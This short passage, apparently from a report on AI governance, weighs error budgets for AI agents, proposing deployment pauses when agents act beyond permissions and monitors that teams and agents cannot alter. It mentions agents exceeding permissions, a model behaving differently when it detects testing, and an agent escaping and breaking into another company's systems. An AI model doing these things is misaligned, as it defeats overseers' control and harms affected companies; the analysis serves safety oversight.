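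The evidence for error budgets comes mostly from companies' descriptions of their own practice, not from comparisons with similar companies. Error budgets still make sense where failures are frequent, do little harm and are easy to count. An AI developer could use one for minor violations, for example by pausing new agent deployments if agents attempt an action outside their permissions in more than one task in 10,000. The count would have to come from a monitor that neither the product team nor the agents could alter. OpenAI did not meet that condition before July 2026, because its monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the attack began.

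For rarer failures the method requires too much data. To be 95 per cent confident that a violation occurs in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 representative tasks with no violations. Even that would prove little if the model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. A budget also treats some failures as acceptable. That makes sense for a web page that loads slowly, but not for an agent that breaks into another company's systems, where one confirmed escape should be enough to stop the tests.
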